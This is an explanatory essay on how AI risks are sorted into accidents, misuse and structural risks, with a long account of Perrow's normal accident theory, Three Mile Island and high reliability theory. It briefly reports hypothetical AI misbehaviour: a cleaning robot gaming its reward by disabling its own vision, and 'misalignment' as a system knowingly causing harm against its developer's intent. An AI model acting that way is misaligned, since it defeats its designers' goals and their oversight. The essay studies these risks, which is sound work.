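# Normal accidents and structural risk: two meanings of "structure" in arguments about AI

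## Two meanings of "structure" and the sorting of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them into accidents, misuse and structural risks. It is easy to classify a chatbot's bad medical advice as an accident, or a fraudster's cloning of somebody's voice as misuse. It is harder to decide between an accident and a structural risk when an AI system running part of a power grid, a market or a cloud service makes a mistake, other automated systems react within seconds, and the failure spreads across a region.

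Much of the answer depends on which of two meanings "structure" has. Engineers, and sociologists who study industrial disasters, use it to mean system architecture, the way the parts of a technical system or an organisation connect. Most other social scientists use it to mean social structure: the incentives, rules, roles and distribution of power that shape people's choices. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory explains disasters by system architecture. It holds that some systems are so intricate and have so little slack that they will sooner or later have accidents no one could foresee. The phrase "structural risk" entered AI governance with the social meaning, but authors have since used it for both, sometimes within a single definition.

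### Pipework and price wars

Two vessels in a chemical plant share a drain line. A valve on the line sticks, and liquid from one vessel backs up into the other, mixing two substances that the designers meant to keep apart. The layout of the pipes explains the accident, regardless of who was on shift or how the company paid them. The remedy is also to change the pipes, either by giving each vessel its own line or by adding a holding tank to take the overflow. The tank would provide slack, which is spare time, stock or capacity that absorbs a failure before it spreads.

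Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One cuts its price by a penny, the other matches it, and within a month both are selling at a loss. The stations are not physically connected, and neither manager has blundered, since each cut made sense given what the other station charged. A new manager at either station would face the same choice and would probably cut as well. To end the price war, somebody has to change the situation, for instance through a merger or a legal minimum price.

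Both explanations draw attention away from the part or the person nearest to the harm, so they are easy to confuse. But they lead to different remedies, such as new pipes in one case and a merger in the other, and neither remedy would solve the other problem. Both explanations can also apply to the same accident. If the chemical company ran a single drain line because a rival had undercut it, the pipework explains how the liquids met, and the competition explains why the company built the pipework that way.

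### Accidents and misuse

Before 2019, the usual way of sorting AI risks had no category for structure in either sense. Maas (2018), for instance, loosely grouped the challenges of AI governance into "(ab)use" and "accident". Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the examples of fake video used for political disruption and drones that could serve as mobile explosive devices.

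*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a machine-learning paper, gave an early definition of accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from badly designed AI systems used in the real world. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase in its way; if it is rewarded for finding no mess, it may disable its own vision. The paper traces such failures to the designer, who may have specified the wrong objective, may know the right one but be unable to check the system against it often enough, or may have the right objective but train the system on poor data or with too limited a model.

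In each case, an accident is judged by what one designer wanted from one system. This standard gave engineers something definite to fix, but it left no obvious place for harm that arises between systems when each does what its own designer wanted. Perrow's normal accident, or system accident, is different because it comes from several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates his point that complexity and tight coupling (the absence of slack between parts) can make a failure hard to understand or contain for anyone who looks only at individual components. It adds that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions.

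Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and they named energy systems among the safety-critical settings where such failures worry analysts. Six years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided AI risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. So a grid failure caused by one controller's bad decision counts as an accident or something close to it. A failure that spreads because other automated systems react is harder to classify, since no one system's error accounts for its size.

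### The structural perspective of 2019

Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, thought that sorting risks into only misuse and accidents left out earlier causes. Analysts who use only these two categories tend to look at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. The resulting policies are guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for those at fault. Yet a technology that works just as its makers intended can also create risk by changing the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions, as the interlocking railway timetables of 1914 may have done for Europe's governments.

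Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to look in two directions, the first of which is how AI can alter social structure. Their main case is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. By improving the collection and processing of data, AI might let a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be secure. A state that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of war, although the war itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

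Social structure also shapes AI. Competition can push developers into risks they might otherwise avoid, as when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake of a self-driving car. The pressure is harder to relieve between states, because no higher authority sets rules for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their machines' speed put it at a disadvantage.

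Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structural" from the social sciences' standard contrast between structure and agency, that is, between the circumstances that press on people and people's own power to act. They applied the contrast by asking what each kind of analyst would change. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or without access, while an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Either way, better behaviour by one agent would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

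Later definitions of structural risk still include the question of whether a change in one actor's or one system's behaviour would have removed the harm or the risk (the single-actor test). In their 2019 essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed an answer, with hedging, and illustrated it but did not test it. Anyone who relies on that assumption for a power grid therefore has to show that it holds there.

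The avalanche also fits an idea about incentives poorly, because a steep slope is a physical condition. The comparison would work equally well for a chemical plant whose layout makes a disaster likely whichever valve sticks first. Dafoe (2019), a set of slides from the same year, gives a similarly loose list of eight "structural sources of risk". Competitive incentives and unclear responsibility belong to social structure, but the list also includes the facts that the problem moves fast and is highly technical, which describe the technology and not the pressures on the people around it.

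### How the meanings get mixed

By 2023 the origin of the term "structural" was no longer obvious even to people who worked on AI safety. On LessWrong, an online forum where many of them post, Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He thought that most of that risk was "structural", as with climate change. In the comments, Scott Emmons asked where the term came from, since the related literature he had seen in the engineering field of system safety used "systemic". Another reader pointed him to the 2019 essay and quoted its sentence on structure and agency. This answered his question but left open whether Krueger's "structural" meant the same thing as the engineers'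 "systemic".

The same thread shows that the choice of word affects who gets the blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, remarked that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted the point but worried that if nobody mentions structure, people will conclude that developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them towards less care. Emmons and Dafoe both joined Shah on the 2025 paper. Its summary chart gives "incentives, culture, etc." as the key driver of structural risks, which is the social scientists' meaning, but the longer account adds "complex interactions", which could describe a power grid as well as a market.

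Writers used "systemic" and "structural" interchangeably from the beginning. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview page from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed Dafoe's worries about mass unemployment and oligopoly as "extreme systemic risks", nine months before he and Zwetsloot called such effects structural in their essay. Later in 2019, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, cited that essay and proposed a "structural approach" to what they called "systemic risks". In their hypothetical case, an AI platform correctly forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Prices jump, growers hoard, and people far away go hungry. The platform has not failed, and the harm comes from what the forecast gives people reason to do. The harm arises as it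 does in a price war, on a larger scale, but is labelled "systemic", the term Emmons knew from engineering.

Some work uses "systemic" to describe how far a harm reaches, whatever its cause. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gathers definitions from complexity science, nuclear safety and finance, and finds that they involve harm to large portions of an entire system, cascades (failures that spread from part to part) and limited predictability. Both a bank run and a blackout fit that description, so calling a risk systemic doesn't show whether its cause lies in connections between parts or in incentives.

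Writing on AI still often uses "structure" in the engineers' sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses a graphical notation to show a system's structure, meaning how AI agents, ordinary software, people and subsystems interact. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), risk depends on "system structure", and the best defence is a design without points of hazard. Organisations have structure in both senses, as a layout and as a set of pressures. When Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, write of "structural dynamics" behind the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, they mean that institutions drift towards failure even while complying with their own safety processes. A reader cannot tell from the word "structural" alone whether reporting lines or incentives caused these failures.

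*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) merges the two meanings most completely. It cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, yet defines structural risks as those that stem from "interactions between components of the surrounding system", gives rules and incentives as examples of such components, and describes ripple effects and cascades. Its main case is a government body that forecasts world politics with a language model. Because the forecasts are hard to check, analysts come to trust them, and the body cuts back its own forecasters. Other organisations adopt the tool for fear of falling behind. That fear is an incentive, which a rule or a shared standard might ease. The loss of the human forecasters is a loss of slack, which the body could restore by keeping some of them on, whatever its rivals do. Pilditch sensibly recommends acting on several points at once, but his definition does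 not help anyone distinguish the incentive from the loss of slack.

One can take any of three views of the grid failure. On the accident view, which suits Maas's two-way sorting, a widespread failure of AI-integrated infrastructure is an accident, and the connections between the parts explain how it spread. On the structural view, automated interdependence, in which systems with different owners react to each other without a person in between, belongs with what Shah and colleagues call structural risks. These are harms from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single one of them would have prevented. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, sets out the perspective view, on which "structural" names a way to examine any risk. The same failure can then be an accident and have structural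 causes.

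## How interactive complexity and tight coupling produce accidents

The accident view of a spreading grid failure depends on normal accident theory, which Perrow built from one case. In 1979 a US government commission asked him to help investigate the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He had never thought about industrial accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Investigators then usually blamed a faulty machine or a careless operator, which left little for a sociologist to explain. He published his explanation in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981) and extended it to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and weapons in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999).

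Perrow had until then explained organisations largely by power, but he quickly decided that something else was involved at Three Mile Island. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he called it a dimension of organisational structure (complexity) and of process (tight coupling). "Structure" here means the arrangement of parts, such as which pump feeds which pipe and which operator reports to which manager.

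### Linear and complex interactions

Perrow assumed that everything people build can fail, whether through its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, or environment. Engineers know this, so they add backups and alarms to deal with each failure. His theory is about what happens when two or more failures interact in a way that the backups do not cover.

Parts interact linearly when one affects the next in an expected sequence, or when people can easily see the connection. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle stops the work behind it but does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A crane dropping its load on a boiler would also be a linear interaction. Nobody planned for the crane to affect the boiler, but the operator can see the danger and tries not to swing loads over the boiler.

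Interactions are complex when they follow an unplanned or unfamiliar path that people cannot see or cannot understand at the time. Perrow gives the case of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The wreck made a small gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and a spark set off the vapour. The crew used water hoses, which spread the oil. The cargo and the engines interacted because they were next to each other, not because anyone had designed a connection between them.

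Some complex interactions are intended but so rare that people forget them. At one nuclear plant, workers who wanted clean water opened a tap before other valves were in the right position, and radioactive gas came out of it.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists the characteristics of each kind of system, given here in plainer words.

| | Mostly linear system | Complex system |
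|---|---|---|
| Layout | Equipment spread out | Unrelated equipment close together |
| Connections | Each part serves one purpose | One part serves several subsystems, so its failure disturbs them all |
| Subsystems | Separate | Interlinked |
| Staff and materials | Easy to swap | Hard to replace |
| Feedback loops | Few | Many, some of them unintended |
| Controls | Separate, with one purpose each | Several, which affect each other |
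| Information | Direct readings | Readings from which operators must infer the state of the system |
| Understanding | Extensive | Limited |

Many of these features come from trying to make systems more efficient. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. But if the heat exchanger between them fails, both stages go wrong at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The operators then see the symptoms of both problems mixed together.

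Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classed universities as complex but fighter plane production as linear, because its many steps follow a known order. Systems differ in complexity by degree, since the great majority of interactions in every system are linear. Piccard (2011), in his review *Normal Accidents*, estimates that perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in a system prone to Perrow's accidents, compared with 99% in others, so a fairly small increase in hidden connections can matter a great deal.

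### Tight and loose coupling

Interactive complexity can keep operators from understanding what is happening. How tightly the system is coupled determines how long they have to work out the problem and whether it spreads in the meantime. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly and directly changes another.

| | Loosely coupled system | Tightly coupled system |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Steps can wait | Steps cannot wait |
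| Order of steps | Can change | Fixed |
| Ways to reach the goal | Several | One |
| Supplies, equipment and staff | Some to spare | Little to spare |
| Buffers and backups | People can often find them on the spot | Only what the designers built in |
| Substitutes | People can often find them on the spot | Few, and planned in advance |

Tightly coupled systems can survive failures, but mostly those that the designers foresaw, because there is little time or material with which to improvise. A university can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and students can take many of their courses in a different order, but a chemical reaction continues while somebody looks for a spare part. At Three Mile Island, though, engineers improvised by keeping the coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling the core. One soon failed in the intense radiation, but the other ran for days.

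Perrow observed that designers of loosely coupled systems may count on people to improvise and so leave out even obvious safety devices.

### Component failure accidents and system accidents

Perrow used the word "accident" only for events that damage a whole subsystem or the whole system. He called it an incident when only a valve or a single unit, such as a steam generator, failed.

Perrow then divided accidents by whether anyone had anticipated how the failures would connect. In a component failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system (or normal) accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with the failure of some part and can involve several failures, so the number of broken parts doesn't distinguish them. The size of the disaster doesn't either. A dam that bursts because one section gives way may drown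 thousands, but Perrow counts this as a component failure accident because engineers understand the sequence.

Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of one is an inherent property of the system, which makes one inevitable in the end, not because they are frequent. He compared this to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." System accidents were rare even in nuclear power, the industry he worried about most. Piccard reports that US nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents, which comes to 15 to 30 a year. Most of these system accidents did little harm.

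*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a web page on aviation safety, points out that complexity and coupling are states of a system, and a state alone does not produce an event. Something has to fail first. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable therefore also depends on his argument that something always fails in a large enough system.

Perrow later made the test stricter. In 2012 he described a normal accident as one in which everybody tries very hard to be safe, but the combination of complexity and coupling brings the system down anyway. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did not qualify because the company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He also excluded Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which he blamed on serious, avoidable mistakes. In such cases complexity and coupling contributed to the disaster but did not cause it. The theory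 therefore excludes much of what the public considers a typical industrial catastrophe.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

A reactor of the type at Three Mile Island has two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carries heat from the nuclear core to a heat exchanger. There it heats the water in the secondary loop, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. If the secondary loop stops, the core loses its main way of getting rid of heat.

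On 28 March 1979 the pumps in the secondary loop of the plant's second reactor stopped. They probably stopped because about a cup of water leaked from the seals of a system that purifies the secondary water and produced a false control signal. The turbine shut down, as it should have.

Emergency pumps then started, but no water reached the secondary loop because maintenance workers had closed the pumps' valves two days earlier. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running. Two lights on the control panel might have alerted them to the closed valves, but a repair tag hung over one of the lights. Eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.

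The reactor shut down automatically by inserting rods that stop the chain reaction. But the core stayed hot, because the products of fission keep giving off heat for days. This heat had no way out, so pressure in the primary loop rose and a relief valve opened to let some coolant escape. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was shut, but it was wired to show only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators therefore believed that the primary loop was sealed while it was draining. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the local citizens' group TMIA, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of the system's capacity.

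Piccard puts all four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) within the first thirteen seconds. Perrow noted that three of them had happened before and that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The operators' training then made things worse. The core needed cold water, and high-pressure pumps began to supply it. But the operators also had to watch the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water in its lower half and a cushion of steam in its upper half. Without that cushion, a sudden shock can break the pipes, so standard procedure was to reduce the injection of water when the tank seemed about to fill. It seemed about to fill now because the open relief valve had lowered the pressure so far that steam bubbles were forming in the primary loop and pushing water into the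 tank. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators inferred that the loop had too much water when it had too little, and they cut the injection.

They also had to shut down the main coolant pumps because steam bubbles could have damaged them, and this further reduced the flow of water through the core. More than half of the core melted. The fuel's metal casing reacted with water and produced hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building 33 hours into the accident, producing about half the pressure that the building was designed to withstand. By Perrow's account, the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed.

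People in an emergency form a tentative picture of what is happening and act on it. If the first few results fit, Piccard explains, they tend to forget that the picture was tentative, and later readings that contradict it puzzle them when they should make them doubt it. At Three Mile Island, most of what the operators could see fitted the belief that the relief valve was shut.

Investigators and Perrow disagreed over how much of the accident at Three Mile Island the operators' conduct explains. The President's Commission on the accident, which reported in October 1979, found human, institutional and mechanical failures. It held that deficient training had left the staff unprepared and that their improper actions had made a minor incident serious. Perrow replied, in a line that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". TMIA's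 account correctly lists three ways in which the plant could have escaped with a minor inconvenience: the valve could have closed, the operators could have noticed that it had not and closed a backup valve, or they could have left the injection pumps on. The dispute is over whether the operators had reason to take these steps at the time. Perrow thought they did not, because even the designers had not conceived that steam bubbles could produce such misleading readings, so no course could have taught the operators about them. Some later critics have rejected his reading even of this case, which best fits his theory.

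### The chart of systems

Perrow treated complexity and coupling as separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. He used his own estimates to place industries and organisations on a chart, with one axis running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
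| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms |

A fault in a dam is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. Universities produce many surprises, but people there usually have time to deal with them and other ways to get things done. In most factories, faults are fairly easy both to understand and to stop. System accidents happen mainly in the top right-hand quarter, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, so operators have to work out a hidden interaction while its effects are spreading.

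Military early warning illustrates that quarter. Perrow describes a false alarm that began with a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. The US air defence command, NORAD, constantly sent a test message to its command posts to confirm that the line was open. The test had the same format as a real attack warning, except that the number of missiles was zero. When the chip failed, the zero became a two, and then other numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. As with the relief valve at Three Mile Island, headquarters knew what it had told its equipment to send but had no monitor showing what was actually sent. The system's only slack came from independent sources of information, NORAD's satellites and radars. Neither had detected a launch, so NORAD determined in less than three minutes that the alarm was false.

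Perrow put power grids among the linear systems. He saw a grid as tightly coupled but understandable, so a blackout that spreads along known paths would be a component failure accident by his definition, however large. His chart therefore does not directly support calling every spreading blackout a normal accident. Anyone who does so would have to argue that automation has moved the grid toward the complex side of his chart, for instance by adding feedback loops, controllers that affect each other, and readings that people can only interpret indirectly.

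A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. Pressure to produce can push a system the other way. In 1967 the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, a large oil tanker, took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because if he missed high water at his destination he would have to wait five days. Fishing boats delayed his turn, the wheel was still set to automatic steering when he needed it, and the ship ran aground and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. The commercial incentive had changed the system's architecture by leading him to take the ship closer to the rocks, with less time to correct a mistake.

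Perrow acknowledged the influence of production pressure but kept it separate from his explanation. In his 2001 entry, the purest system accident happens with no production pressure and no serious mistake by anyone. Pressure causes more small failures, which creates more opportunities for them to interact, but how they interact still depends on how the system connects them.

### A toy cascade

A small calculation, not Perrow's own, illustrates what tight coupling does to a system. In a very large network, each part has five others that depend on it. When a part fails, each of its five dependents fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. If one part fails by chance, how many failures will there be in all?

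The first failure causes 5*q* further failures on average. Each of those causes another 5*q*, and so on, so the average total, counting the first, is

1 + 5*q* + (5*q*)² + (5*q*)³ + … = 1 / (1 − 5*q*),

provided that 5*q* is less than 1. If 5*q* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

| *q* | Failures that each failure causes, on average | Average size of the cascade | Chance that the first failure spreads no further |
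|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 59% |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | No limit | 24% |

The threshold is at *q* = 0.20. Well below it, a small cut in safety margins makes little difference. Close to it, the same cut could raise *q* from 0.18 to 0.19, which doubles the average cascade from 10 failures to 20. Above the threshold, some cascades still die out. At *q* = 0.25, about 55% stop after four or five failures on average, and the rest grow until the network runs out of parts. An operator could therefore see several cascades die out in a row and wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

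Slack lowers *q*. If a holding tank, a battery or some spare time saves each dependent part in 60% of the cases in which it would otherwise have failed, a network with *q* = 0.25 drops to *q* = 0.10, and the average cascade goes from having no limit to two failures. The first part still fails as often as before, but its failure spreads to fewer of the parts that depend on it.

The calculation represents coupling much better than complexity. Every failure in it spreads to a known dependent, so on Perrow's definition even a cascade that destroys the whole network would be a component failure accident. Giving each part a sixth dependent that appears on no drawing, like the engine room next to the tanker's pump room, adds a little complexity. At *q* = 0.18, engineers who didn't know about these links would expect cascades of about ten failures. With the hidden links, each failure causes 6 × 0.18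 = 1.08 more on average, which puts the network over the threshold even though no safety margin has changed. The calculation also leaves out single events, such as a flood or a software fault, that can disable many parts at once.

### The conflict over control

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage because tight coupling calls for centralised decisions while complex interactions call for decentralised ones. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, so an operator who departs from the procedure may upset some other part of the plant, and only people at the top have a view of the whole. In a complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and no procedure covers, so the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to investigate and act on what they find.

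At Three Mile Island, the operators followed a rule from above about the pressuriser, and the rule was wrong for their situation. Yet a plant in which every operator ignored the rules on a hunch would hardly be safer. Perrow wrote that he and his colleagues had gone over the problem endlessly and recognised the need for both central and local control, but "could not find a way to have both". Operators at some chemical plants coped with emergencies by overriding the automatic system and shutting down sections by hand, which in effect loosened the coupling.

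In practice, risky systems tended towards centralisation, because designers and managers prefer to keep power at the top. Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign such systems on a large scale and accept the loss of efficiency. He also worried that society might respond to dangerous technology by building highly centralised, authoritarian organisations to run it.

### Why more safety devices may not help

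The usual response to an accident is to add an alarm or a backup. Perrow did not claim that such devices are useless, but according to *Normal Accidents* (1985), a review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, he argued that there is no reason to expect them to prevent every accident. They can fail, as any part can, and engineers can design them only for the dangers they have thought of. An accident may also be too big for them. The reviewer's example is Bhopal, where the gas reached a pressure beyond the limits of the device that should have neutralised it.

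A device added for safety or testing may also create a danger, because it is one more part with its own connections. The Fermi reactor near Detroit contained pieces of zirconium sheet metal that an advisory committee had insisted on as a safety measure, and that did not appear on the blueprints. The flow of coolant tore one loose and carried it to a place where it blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, so it shows only that safety devices can start trouble. A short circuit in a testing device drained the power from one of the US Ranger lunar probes before it reached the moon. According to the publisher's page for Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

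People also use up the extra safety. When ships got radar, captains who would once have stopped or crawled through fog went faster, since they could see other ships as dots on a screen. Collins recounts in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that as more ships got radar, those other ships sped up too, and there were more collisions between ships using it. This problem comes from captains' incentives, whereas the loose sheet metal at the Fermi reactor was a problem of layout. Engineers could have fastened the metal more firmly, but better radar would not make captains slow down.

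Whether a device helps therefore depends on what it connects. In the toy cascade, a holding tank that only absorbs an overflow lowers *q*. An automatic controller that reads signals from several parts and acts on all of them may also lower *q*, but it adds links, possibly including some that nobody has thought through.

### What to abandon, restrict or improve

If some systems are bound to have accidents that nobody can foresee, the sensible question is how much harm those accidents could do. Perrow compared systems by their potential for catastrophe, from system accidents and component failures together, and by the cost of replacing them with something else. He sorted them into three groups:

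- **Abandon:** nuclear weapons and nuclear power, where he thought the potential catastrophe too great and the alternatives affordable.
- **Restrict:** some marine transport and research that recombines DNA, which society would find hard to give up but could make less dangerous with considerable effort.
- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety, where the risk is lower or the alternatives are expensive, and where modest efforts would help.

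He gave special weight to who gets hurt. Operators and passengers accept some risk, but people who live near a plant have not agreed to any, and future generations cannot agree. This is largely why he put nuclear power in the first group but not chemical plants, which are also complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's treatment of costs is weaker than his treatment of accidents. The 1985 reviewer found his economics vague. Perrow granted that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic disruption and said only that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. He also left ordinary pollution out of his count of victims because it is not an accident, though it may be a large part of the harm from the coal plants that would replace reactors. Normal accident theory therefore can't justify abandoning a technology without a further judgement about what the alternatives would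 cost and whom they would harm.

In 2001 Perrow listed some less drastic measures: making companies pay the full cost of their accidents, running smaller operations, moving them away from cities and loosening the coupling. For example, engineers did not need to put pools of used nuclear fuel on top of reactors, where one failure could affect both. Perrow recommended changes to incentives, such as making companies pay, as well as changes to layout, such as moving the pools, and treated them as compatible.

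By then Perrow had also become less sure how far the theory applies beyond a single plant or aircraft. Many people had feared that computers would fail together at the start of 2000, because older software stored years as two digits. There were plenty of failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow gave much of the credit to the repairs people had made beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He wrote that the theory suits single "hard-wired" systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other.

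Perrow contrasted two pictures of how such systems connect. In the engineers' "grid", connections are fixed and a failure spreads along them. In the sociologists' "web", relationships overlap, dissolve and form again, and people find unplanned routes around a failure. Both pictures describe how a system is arranged, so Perrow was still writing about system architecture even when he called a view "sociological".

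The evidence on separate organisations is mixed. Perrow also cited the sociologist Lee Clarke's study of a government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The contamination was a simple component failure accident, but the public and private organisations that responded to it fought over its cause, who was responsible and the clean-up, and their failures cascaded. Perrow took this to mean that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. A power grid whose automated controllers belong to different companies lies somewhere between these cases, and whether his theory covers it depends on how much slack there is between the companies' systems.

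## Objections to normal accident theory, its rivals and its tests

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years without a disaster, which seems to contradict Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled systems cannot avoid accidents. From the late 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied several of these organisations: two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, the managers of a utility grid and fire-fighting teams. The researchers called them high reliability organisations and concluded that the right behaviour and attitudes can prevent system accidents.

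### High reliability theory

In these researchers' account, the leaders of such an organisation agree that safety is a goal alongside performance, staff learn from near misses as well as accidents, and several people check each critical step. On a carrier, at least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft. The psychologist Karl Weick and his co-authors added that people in these organisations habitually dwell on failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to experience.

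The researchers also disputed Perrow's view that no organisation can be both centralised and decentralised. They argued that authority can shift with the situation. An aircraft carrier has a chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking seaman can call off a landing.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues doubted that these cases test Perrow's theory at all. They pointed out that air traffic control has slack by design, as does a carrier in peacetime, which can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves described organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is what Perrow thought people lack in a complex system. The utility grid doesn't refute him either, since he classed grids as tightly coupled but linear.

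The seaman's authority works because he can only stop a landing, and a plane that flies on over an empty sea is usually safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Removing that danger requires changing the whole airport's procedures or layout. An automatic controller that shuts down its own equipment poses the same problem if the rest of the system needs that equipment.

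Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected to the label "high reliability". Roberts had proposed applying it to organisations that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. But a dangerous plant could fail at any second, so even one with daily deaths might qualify. They preferred accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure carrier landings do worse than many other high-risk activities.

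The researchers had also picked organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. Perrow similarly criticised accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find after a disaster and never visit the plants that had the same conditions but no disaster. His own theory has the same weakness because he built it mainly from accidents.

Safety also competed with few other goals in the organisations they studied. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, by contrast, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the space station. Leveson and colleagues found only one programme that clearly put safety first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE, which had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure. But SUBSAFE protects one narrow property of a submarine, and the navy has no competitors to undercut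 it.

### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the record of US nuclear weapons. He examined accidents and near misses and, according to Perrow's summary in *Accidents, Normal*, found high reliability theory inadequate, although the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation had seemed to support it. Training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and the lessons they did draw could make matters worse. Group interests, production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety.

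Perrow had a stake in that verdict. Leveson and colleagues, who admired the book, thought that the near misses it described could equally show how lucky the country had been or how well its defences worked. Both sides agree that there have been no accidental detonations, so counting them can't settle the matter.

Sagan also changed the theory he favoured by giving two further reasons why risky systems have accidents: people can take in and weigh only so much information (bounded rationality), and groups within an organisation pursue their own interests. Perrow welcomed both additions. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objected that such additions are presented as expanding the theory but actually replace it.

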